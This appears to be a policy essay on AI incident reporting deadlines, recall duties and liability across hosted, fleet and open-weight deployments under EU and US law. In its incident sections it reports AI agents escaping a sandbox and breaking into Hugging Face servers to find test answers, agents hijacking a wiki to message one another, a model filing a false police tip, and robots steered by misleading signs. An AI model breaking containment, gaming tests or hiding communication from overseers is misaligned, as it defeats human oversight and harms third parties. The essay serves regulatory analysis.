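| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Discovery of a "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
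| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Large developers of similar models | Learning of a critical safety incident | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| NHTSA's standing order | Companies that make or operate automated vehicles | Notice of a crash with the system in use | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for many lesser ones | In place since 2021; relaxed in June 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of connected products | Awareness of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | Since 11 September 2026 |

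Article 55 covers only models that the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, so providers of smaller models have no duty under it to report incidents. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

Article 73 covers systems such as a robot or a medical device. The 15 days for reporting can run from when the provider or, where applicable, "the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, according to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 73*. A robot maker might therefore have less time than it expects if the parcel company using its robots is slow to tell it about an accident. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the high-risk duties that EU lawmakers agreed to postpone. Once Article 73 applies, the AI Office will receive the reports on some systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose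 model, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets the shortest deadline, but only an attack or a security incident triggers its reporting duty. The duty also covers products that manufacturers sold before it began. A robot maker that learns that people are using false signs to hijack its machines has 24 hours to send an early warning, through a shared EU platform, to a national cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

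In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed their laws, and Illinois followed in 2026. Federal law could still override (preempt) these state laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not cancel any of them, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

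### What each developer can see

The developer of a hosted model can log every request and answer, with the time and the customer's account. In the sign example, its log might contain the robot's camera image, the words "TURN RIGHT" and the model's instruction to turn. The developer could then search for other cases in which the model followed a similar sign. But the log ends with the model's answer, so it does not show whether the robot turned or whether anyone was in the way.

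Logs also expire. Anthropic set a 30-day limit for Fable 5, so a complaint that arrives after six weeks might come too late to check. Some business customers negotiate contracts under which the host stores nothing.

A fleet operator sees both the decision and its result. Its robots can record camera footage, the model's proposed action, the software version and any collisions. A jolt can trigger an alert within seconds. The operator will still miss some harm, such as a pedestrian who falls while jumping out of the robot's way, but it has much better records than a host.

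The developer of an open-weight model receives no records from other people's copies. It can learn of an accident only if a user, journalist, researcher or authority describes it, and the description may not mention the model. The company that built the robot involved in the accident may have fine-tuned and renamed the weights, or bought them from someone who had.

A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident therefore places the lightest duty on developers that can observe the fewest incidents. It also gives every developer a reason to avoid looking closely for them. An open-weight developer does have one advantage once it knows about an accident, because anyone with the same weights can test the model. An outside laboratory could run the robot's camera image through the published weights to check whether the model makes the same mistake, without the developer's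 cooperation.

### Looking for incidents outside the company

The code of practice is meant to correct for this by making developers look for incidents. Under Measure 9.1, signatories commit to reviewing sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also commit to telling users, companies that build on the model and other outsiders about any channels for reporting incidents to the developer or the authorities.

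Several of the further examples of monitoring in Measure 3.5 would work for published weights. A developer can offer an anonymous reporting form, pay people who find faults, talk regularly with people the model affects, and search public forums, code repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Other examples depend on control of the model, such as monitoring hidden chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), which the code suggests only for models whose weights people cannot download.

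Signatories must consider the examples in Measure 3.5 but need not use them all. The commitments in Measure 9.1 are firmer. Under these two measures, a signatory that missed a widely reported accident would have to explain to a regulator how it had been searching for incidents. A developer that has not signed, such as Meta, must still report serious incidents under Article 55 if its model poses systemic risk, but it does not have to follow the code's specific search methods.

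People outside the developer can also report directly to authorities. The European Commission has opened a complaint tool for people and businesses that suspect a breach of the AI Act (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to let both developers and members of the public report critical safety incidents.

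Under the code, the initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the developer's response, but only as far as the developer knows them. The developer must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The final report should include a root cause analysis with the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. A host can take the inputs and outputs from its logs, but the developer of an open-weight model has to ask whoever ran the copy.

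### Logs that nobody checked in time

A developer can have good records and still report an incident late. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*.

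Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. The company described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

None of the deadlines in the table clearly applied to the tip, because a message in a spam folder is not serious harm. But if detectives had believed it and arrested an innocent person, the code's 15 days would probably have started only when Anthropic found the submission. By then the person might have spent two months in jail.

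After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into another company, Anthropic reviewed over 141,000 of its own records, according to Faegre Drinker, and also disclosed hacking incidents that had occurred during security tests. Records are much more useful if a person or a reliable program checks them soon after the event.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's July incident is the most serious publicly known test of these reporting rules. The company was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software flaws. It had turned off its usual cybersecurity classifiers to measure the models' full ability. It ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

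The models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied code packages to the sandbox. According to OpenAI (2026), they then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

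The table combines dates from Constantin's article and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw a model reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; the staff on call let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, then repaired the affected software and resumed testing |
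| 11 July | The models began running code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its models to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public |

The code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI linked the break-in to its models on 20 July, so the deadline counted from that date was 25 July. A deadline counted from the break-in itself would have been 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Developers could not meet a deadline based on the event alone in such cases, so the deadline has to depend on some form of awareness.

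But when the reporting deadline starts to run depends on whose awareness counts. One OpenAI team had seen unauthorised internet access in May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know how significant that was. The May and June sightings came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they could not have triggered a reporting deadline for that attack. They might have triggered an earlier deadline for the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, if that intrusion was serious enough.

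The US Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company as knowing what it would have known if it had exercised reasonable care. It normally allows no more than five days for important safety information to reach the chief executive from an employee who can recognise it. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for a developer to use poor communication between its teams as an excuse for not reporting an incident. It would help less with published weights, because even a careful developer cannot discover an accident that nobody has described in public.

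The break-in also showed that a victim may be unable to identify the model behind an attack. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI could link the attack to its model because it had matching records. If someone had carried out the attack with a downloaded model on a private computer, the model's developer would have had no such records. Unless the attacker talked or investigators seized the computer, the developer's reporting period might never have started.

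### Did the AI Act require a report?

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told both the public and the EU's AI Office about the incident. It concludes that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. The disagreement is mainly about models that a developer uses internally and never releases.

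The argument against a duty starts with the Act's definitions. They exclude from "general-purpose model" any model that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing it on the market, and they define a provider as a company that places a model on the market. A lawyer reads these definitions together in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) (roughly, "When unreleased AI models come into the law's view"). On that reading, the duties in the general-purpose chapter, including incident reporting, depend on release, and it is at least doubtful that they apply to a research model under test.

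Those who favour a duty point to the limits of the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development only before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that this period ends with any deployment, internal or external, so a company may lose the exemption once it starts using a system internally. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out several readings for and against this view. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because it stays in-house.

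This argument has a gap, because the Act defines "putting into service" for AI systems, while Article 55 binds the providers of models. Recital 97 partly connects the two by treating a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. But it makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A coding model that OpenAI's engineers use every day to build ChatGPT might fall outside this exception because it is essential to a product for others. A research prototype in a security test looks more like an internal process, but less so once it breaks into another company's systems.

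The research exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained. "Testing in real-world conditions" most naturally describes a test that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep this test contained. But it would be odd for the exemption to protect a company because its containment had failed.

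A duty to report is easier to establish for GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was already on the market. Its agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. So OpenAI probably had to report this incident whatever the status of the research model, if the harm was serious enough. The AI Office would have a weaker case under the text of the Act if the research model had acted alone.

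In late August the Commission confirmed that it had sent information requests to leading developers. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that by October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other companies, and that lawyers were disputing the Act's scope.

American state law might not have required a report either. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to produce this behaviour, deceives its developer to get around controls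 in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI's models had plainly got around their controls, but it was less clear that they had deceived anyone, or that the break-in showed a greater risk of mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need an investigation to answer these questions, which a report is meant to start. They would extend reporting to unexpected dangerous abilities and safety failures, and to models in internal use, which are often more capable than public ones and may run with fewer safeguards. To limit the burden, they suggest that companies send a short notice first and the details after they have dealt with the emergency.

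### Incidents with no obvious victim

OpenAI later reported an incident that may not have met the EU's threshold. Its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Commission confirmed in September 2026 that it had received a report but would not give the date. Outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

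Nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused serious harm. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests why a company might report anyway: under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just promised to disclose more. Hennis also notes that searching public forums, one of the methods in Measure 3.5, could have found the posts. Such searches help even a host, which may miss a pattern spread across thousands of log entries.

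According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. The article notes that the Act does not make fully clear how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

The code partly fills this gap with "near misses", a term the Act does not use. Signatories must take near misses into account when they assess a model's risks, and may have to update their safety report to the AI Office after one. But near misses don't have a reporting deadline of their own. If a robot obeys the wrong sign on an empty street, a signatory could therefore update its safety report without anyone filing an incident report.

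### One injury under three forms of deployment

Suppose that in 2029 a delivery robot in the EU reads "TURN RIGHT" on a car park's board, turns into a cycle lane and breaks a cyclist's hip. Assume the robot counts as a high-risk system, its model is advanced enough for Article 55 to apply, the model's developer has signed the code, and today's deadlines still apply. Both the code and Article 73 set a 15-day limit for reporting serious harm to health. The dates on which people learn of events are invented.

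| Day | Hosted model in another company's robot | Developer's own fleet | Downloaded weights in another company's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's log stores the image and the answer, but no sign of an injury; the robot company learns of the crash | The robot records the crash and alerts the developer | The robot company learns of the crash; the developer receives nothing |
| 1 | The developer still knows nothing | Engineers find the misread sign; the code's clock starts | The developer still knows nothing |
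| 3 | The robot company complains; the developer finds the log entry and the code's clock starts | The developer restricts the fleet | The developer still knows nothing |
| 15 | Last day for the robot company's report under Article 73 | Last day for the developer's report under Article 73 | Last day for the robot company's report under Article 73 |
| 16 | | Last day under the code | |
| 18 | Last day for the developer under the code | | |
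| 70 | | | A researcher's forum post identifies the model; the developer reads it and the code's clock starts |
| 85 | | | Last day for the developer under the code |

The code's deadline in each case is:

last day to report = day the developer learns of its model's involvement + 15

The deadlines are therefore day 18 for the hosted model, day 16 for the fleet and day 85 for the published weights. If the developer never read the forum post or heard about the incident from anyone else, it would have no deadline.

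An authority would still hear about the injury by day 15 in all three cases, because the company that supplies the robot has its own duty to report. But if that company does not name the model, the authority cannot warn others that use it. For the developer's own fleet, Article 73 also requires a report immediately after the developer establishes the causal link, so a developer that found the misread sign on day 1 could not wait until day 15.

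In the United States, NHTSA's order would require the fleet's operator to report within five days if the cyclist went to hospital. The order covers motor vehicles, so it would probably not apply to a small robot that keeps to the pavement. California's law would probably not require a report, since misreading a sign does not fit easily into any of its four categories of incident.

If someone had put up the board to attack the robots, the robot company in the first and third columns would also have to send the early warning required by the Cyber Resilience Act.

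A working channel between the robot company and the developer would make the largest difference. If the robot company, which had downloaded the weights, told the developer about the incident on day 2, the developer's deadline would move from day 85 to day 17. The developer could also start looking for the same fault in other products 68 days sooner.

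## Who can act when the developer cannot

In many deployments, someone other than the developer has the most control over the model. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models on servers in the United States and uses one for its guest and host assistant. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). If the assistant's model proved dangerous, Alibaba could publish a warning, but only Airbnb and the companies that run its servers could switch the assistant off.

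### Six cases of divided control

The table covers six arrangements that don't fit neatly into any of the three forms of deployment. The last column refers to EU law, on the assumption that the AI Act's high-risk rules already apply.

| Case | Who can stop it | Who can change it | Who can see its use | Who can warn users | Who has legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on a commercial host | The host, for its own customers | The host | The host | The host | Mainly the developer, as the model's provider |
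| Closed weights on a customer's own machines | The customer, and the developer if the software needs its permission to run | The developer supplies a fix and the customer installs it | The customer | The developer, which knows its customers | The developer |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Each holder; sites can remove public copies | Each holder | Each holder | The developer, by public notice | The developer for its own release; unclear for the stolen copies |
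| Derivative model | Whoever runs it | The modifier, or anyone with the weights | Whoever runs it | The modifier, if it knows its users | The original developer for the original; the modifier only after a large change |
| Robot fleet running a downloaded model | The fleet's operator | The operator or the robots' maker | The operator | The operator and the maker | The maker, as provider of the system, and the operator, as deployer |
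| Model whose developer has closed | Hosts and other holders | Anyone with the weights and the skill | Whoever runs it | Hosts, download sites and security bodies | Nobody in practice for the model; makers of products built on it keep their own duties |

The gap between who can act and who has the legal duty to act is widest when a commercial host serves an open-weight model. The host can block customers, add filters and search its logs, much like a developer that hosts its own model. But Freshfields notes that the developer remains the provider under the AI Act even if it uploads the model to a repository that someone else runs. The Act defines a distributor as a company that makes an AI *system* available, so a company that hosts only a model has no clear role. If the host adds a chat interface and offers the result under its own name, it becomes the provider of an AI system.

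Some customers run a closed model on their own machines to keep sensitive data on site. The developer has a contract with each of them, so it can send them all a warning or a fix. It could also design the software to require its authorization over the internet at each start, and withhold that authorization after a recall. But a hospital might then lose access to the model whenever its internet connection failed, and customers that want no outside connection would probably reject the requirement.

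After a theft, the developer may not know who has the weights. The Commission's code of practice treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, so its five-day reporting limit applies. California's SB 53 requires developers to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so the state might learn of the theft too late to warn anyone.

A derivative model's name may not show which model it was built on. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model. Until then, a Cursor customer who read a warning about Moonshot's model would have had no reason to act on it.

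The robot fleet is the easiest case because the company that can take the robots out of service also has a duty to do so. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains that a deployer must suspend a high-risk system that poses a risk and keep the logs it generates automatically for at least six months. Those logs could give the model's developer the evidence it lacks.

When a developer shuts down, its hosted models normally stop with its servers, but published weights keep working. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require a manufacturer to inform authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it ceases operations. The Act does not require anyone else to take over patching. Companies that host the model or build products on it would have to repair it themselves or replace it.

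### When a modifier becomes a provider

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold mentioned earlier, a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes it as an indicative test of whether the modifier has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

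If the developer in the sign example trained its model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴. A robot company that fine-tuned the model with 10²¹ operations would have used one six-thousandth of the original amount, so it would not become the model's provider.

Developers often keep the amount of compute used in training secret. A modifier that cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute can use a fixed threshold instead. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

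The European Commission expects most modifiers to fall below the threshold. Its *General FAQ* explains that even those above it have duties only for their modification, such as documenting what they changed. The robot company would still be the provider of its robots.

A company can also become the provider of a model it has not modified. This happens when the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and the company builds the model into a system for the EU market. That company may have no training records and little ability to correct the weights.

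This test is a poor fit for recalls because removing safeguards costs so little. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, far less than a third of the training cost. Merging two models takes even less training, and on a literal reading, a long chain of modifiers could transform a model without any of them crossing the threshold. Someone who publishes a version without safeguards may therefore have no provider duties for it, even though they changed the part that mattered most.

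The one-third figure in the general test is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that removing safeguards significantly changes a model's systemic risk, however little computing it takes. Teichmann calls the boundary a grey area and suggests looking at how much a modification changes the model's behaviour and whether it gives the model a high-risk use.

### Teichmann's four principles

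Teichmann assigns duties according to who controls the AI, who can foresee the harm, who benefits, and who has the skill and resources to act. He applies these principles to the model's provider, the fine-tuner, the integrator that builds the model into a product, and the deployer.

In the sign example, the model's developer can retrain the weights and disclose what it knows about the fault. The robot company, as integrator, chose to let the model steer and can test it on real streets. A parcel company that uses the robots can watch them and take them out of service. Teichmann would not expect a small fine-tuner to repair the base model. The fine-tuner might document the model's limits and test its own narrower use, while the original provider does the fundamental work.

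He argues that publishing the weights shifts the burden to whoever deploys the model, because the developer has given up direct control. This makes sense for stopping a robot but is less convincing for patches and warnings, because the developer may still be the only company able to retrain the model and may profit from the release by selling hosting. Three of the principles can then favor placing the burden on the developer, while control favors placing it on someone else.

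Teichmann's four roles also leave out companies that only host a model or offer it for download. By his own tests, a large commercial host should have substantial duties, because it controls access, earns money from each request and can afford to monitor for faults.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a draft law for American states in July 2026. The draft, *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis), treats the developer of a frontier model as its manufacturer, so that people injured by the model can sue under product liability law. It has no legal force unless a state legislature passes it.

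Someone else becomes the manufacturer only after a "substantial alteration". The developer must prove that the alteration materially affected the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen, and that it was the proximate cause (a sufficiently direct legal cause) of the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, its release would enable.

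The bill's test depends on what the original developer could have expected. Few changes to open-weight models would pass it, because developers know that people fine-tune published weights and remove their safeguards. The original developer would therefore often keep its role under the bill, as it would under the EU's threshold, which depends on how much computing the modifier used.

The bill also treats a company as a distributor if it hosts a model for others in the course of business. An injured person could claim the full amount from any developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, and that company could then seek a contribution from the others. A host that ignored a credible warning about a model would be taking a serious financial risk.

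Under the bill, courts deciding whether a model is defective would consider the developer's monitoring, its processes for updating or withdrawing the model and, for some autonomous models, whether anyone could halt them. A developer that publishes its model's weights would start at a disadvantage on all of these. The bill also requires developers to keep records, including logs of the model's behaviour, for at least six years, and lets a court draw an adverse conclusion if any are missing. It makes no exception for copies that the developer does not run, and a legislature that wanted to keep open releases viable would probably need to add one.

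However, liability works slowly. The bill gives companies a reason to act on a fault but does not require a host to take down a particular model by a particular date.

### Where a recall could be enforced

Repositories, cloud hosts and app stores can each block a different route to a model. A repository such as Hugging Face can block only new downloads, while a cloud host that serves the model can also cut off existing users. A host that only rents out computers may not know which model a customer is running, and searching customers' machines would be a serious intrusion.

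An app store can remove an app that contains the model, and some phone operating systems can disable installed copies. This would help with a faulty assistant on people's phones, but not with delivery robots, which get their software elsewhere.

EU law already gives these companies some duties. Under Article 24 of the AI Act, a distributor that has reason to consider a high-risk system non-compliant must correct, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that another responsible company does so. An app store might count as a distributor, though the Act has no equivalent role for models. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, protects a hosting service from liability for illegal content only if the service acts quickly once it knows about the content. A recalled model does not clearly count as illegal, because the Commission addresses its recall request under Article 93 of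 the AI Act to the provider. A short rule extending these requests to known hosts and repositories would close much of this gap.

Developers could also use agreements with hosts to require them to install fixes and pass on warnings. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot's licence for its open-weight model Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. The clause serves Moonshot's commercial interests, but it also lets the company identify its largest hosts.

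### Export controls at these points

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a developer publishes its weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints, the places in a supply chain that many users must pass through.

The published file is a poor place to apply controls. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule to control exports of the most advanced model weights, but the rule excluded weights that their developers had published (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, 2025). The government rescinded the rule that May.

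A cloud host is more promising, because users have to return to it for every answer. But the legal doubt over the Fable 5 directive applies here too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether answering a prompt sent from abroad is an export. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the directive in court, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that if the Commerce Department does have this power, it could apply it to many other activities involving foreigners. An American cloud company might then need a licence to serve a dangerous open-weight model to customers overseas.

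An export control would be an unusual form of recall, because it could stop a customer in Toronto from using the model but not one in Chicago. Just Security objects that export controls on open models do little about domestic misuse and would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. The objection about checking users is much stronger against controls on downloads than against controls on large hosts, which already have their customers' account and billing details.

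### What the United States did about Chinese models in 2026

American officials and legislators spent much of 2026 considering how to limit the use of Chinese open-weight models. Most of their proposals did not become law.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Removing DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days | Law, through the annual defence act of December 2025 |
| Adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist | An interagency panel approved it, but the administration held off in June 2026 |
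| An executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration in the summer; the administration had not restricted Chinese AI companies by mid-November |
| Promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones | A bill advanced in Congress in September |
| Making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |
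| Barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and listing the models inside products | Recommended by the two House committees on 20 November |

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) says the US government held off in June to avoid friction with Beijing. A month later, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said new listings seemed certain. By mid-October, the government had still not listed any Chinese developer over claims of copying American models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

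The proposed order on hosting came closest to placing a duty on hosts. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing, and doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. The constitutional protection of free speech is one reason for doubt. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

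The disclosure plan would pressure companies such as Airbnb without restricting them. Reuters's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) calls it a "name and shame" campaign. The September bill would also rely on publicity, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations from the committees. The most useful for recalls is an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product and where they came from. With such a list, Cursor's customers could have matched a warning about Moonshot's model to Composer 2.

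Most of these measures depend on a model's country of origin, so they are a poor substitute for a recall. They would restrict a safe Chinese model but not an American one that misread signs. Blacklisting a developer also does not withdraw its models. Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it published the model whose safeguards, according to the House committees, can be removed cheaply.

### Foreign hosts, private copies and lawful users

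MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the government should test open models as it tests closed ones and ban those that fail. He says a ban would make dangerous models much less attractive to ordinary companies and users, because American law can reach hosts and repositories such as Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that a US ban would stop only legitimate users, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that governments ban guns and other harmful things even though criminals may still get them.

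The reply shows that an incomplete ban can still be worthwhile. But MacCarthy goes too far when he says that bad actors would have to use a platform like Hugging Face or a major cloud. Hosts could not have stopped LLaMA from spreading over BitTorrent, and they cannot stop someone with suitable hardware from running a copy at home. IANS reports that a Chinese military project sought models from four developers to run on a network cut off from the internet, where hosts could not have stopped them either.

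MacCarthy sees offshore hosts as the real enforcement problem and proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as leverage. China might have its own reasons to agree. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called in a July speech for openness but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and control. A narrow agreement on models that both governments consider dangerous seems more realistic than a general promise to enforce each other's bans.

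Much of the disruption from removing a model could fall on lawful users. DoorDash told the House committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system, though it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. If a host had to remove a model overnight, services that couldn't replace it quickly could break. In the misread-sign example, a ban on using the model to steer vehicles would avoid this disruption.

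### What a duty on hosts could achieve

A workable duty would start when an authority sent the host a notice naming the affected versions and the danger. If anyone could issue these notices, a competitor could send false ones, and a host might not know whom to believe. The host would then look for the model and its declared derivatives, warn the customers using them, apply the fix or restriction by a set date, and tell the authority what it had done. The authority could allow more time where a sudden shutdown would endanger people.

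This could fix an accidental fault for many customers at once, including those whose model's developer has shut down, but determined attackers would still have their private copies.

An authority could test compliance from outside by sending each host the same set of pictures with misleading signs before and after the deadline and comparing the answers. File fingerprints would help repositories find exact copies, but even a small modification changes the fingerprint, so the authority would also need to test suspected derivatives.

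It is harder to find out whether the duty reduced dangerous use or merely moved it. Suppose the hosts that comply handle 100,000 requests a day for the faulty model before the deadline and 5,000 afterwards, while foreign hosts gain 30,000:

net reduction = (100,000 − 5,000) − 30,000 = 65,000

The hosts' figures would show a fall of 95%, but overall use would have fallen by at most 65% of the original traffic, and by less if some customers had moved to private copies. Use might have fallen anyway because a newer model came out. A good study would therefore track a similar model that had not been recalled for comparison, count downloads as well as hosted requests, and ask a sample of former customers what they switched to. If harmful incidents continued at the same rate while downloads and foreign traffic rose, that would be strong evidence that the duty had mainly inconvenienced lawful users.

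## Should duties depend on how a model is deployed?

Recalling published weights may correct most ordinary use but miss nearly all deliberate misuse. Some people conclude that developers of open-weight models should have lighter duties than companies that host their own models. Others would give open-weight developers stricter duties before publication.

### The argument from control

The case for lighter duties has two premises and a conclusion:

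1. The law should impose a duty only on someone who is able to perform it.
2. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot recall them.
3. So the law should not require a developer to recall published weights.

A court should order a developer to do only what it is able to do. Fining a developer daily for failing to erase every copy of a model's weights would not make anyone safer if it cannot reach those copies. But inability is a much weaker reason to excuse a developer from paying compensation. Someone who sells the same painting to two buyers can deliver it to only one, and still owes the other money. Similarly, a court could make a developer pay for harm from a model it can no longer recall.

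It is also only a complete recall that is impossible, so the argument does not rule out a duty to make a reasonable effort.

The developer can still have many duties overall under this argument. *Responsibility follows control* (Buytaert, 2026) starts from a similar idea and assigns duties to almost everyone. Buytaert, who founded the open-source web software Drupal, argues that publishing weights divides the control a host would keep, and that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to publish; distributors for showing where a file came from and that nobody has tampered with it; companies that build the model into products for what it can do in those products; and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to drink-driving law, which punishes the driver and, in many American states, can also make the bar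 that served the driver pay.

Drupal's security team, like an open-weight developer, cannot update the copies that other people run. It prepares fixes privately, publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade.

### Giving up control by choice

The main reply is that the developer chose to publish the weights and knew it would lose the power to recall them. On this view, the duty should either apply earlier, while the developer can still decide not to publish, or become a duty to pay for the harm.

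This is fair for a planned release, but less fair for stolen weights, because the developer may have done everything reasonable to protect them. The LLaMA leak falls in between, since Meta chose to share the weights, but only with approved researchers.

The reply also assumes that the developer could foresee the problem. Developers know they can't recall published weights, but they can't foresee every danger in them. In the running example, the developer could have used published tests to check for the misread sign, but it could not have tested for an attack invented three years later. A duty to test before release would not cover that attack, but a duty to compensate regardless of fault could.

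Giving up control is also not always blameworthy. The publisher of a chemistry textbook cannot recall the copies it has sold, and few people would hold it liable for a bomb a reader built. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how dangerous the model is. It is persuasive for a model that makes mass-casualty attacks much easier, but it gives little reason to burden the developer of a small model that sorts photographs.

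### California's shutdown rule

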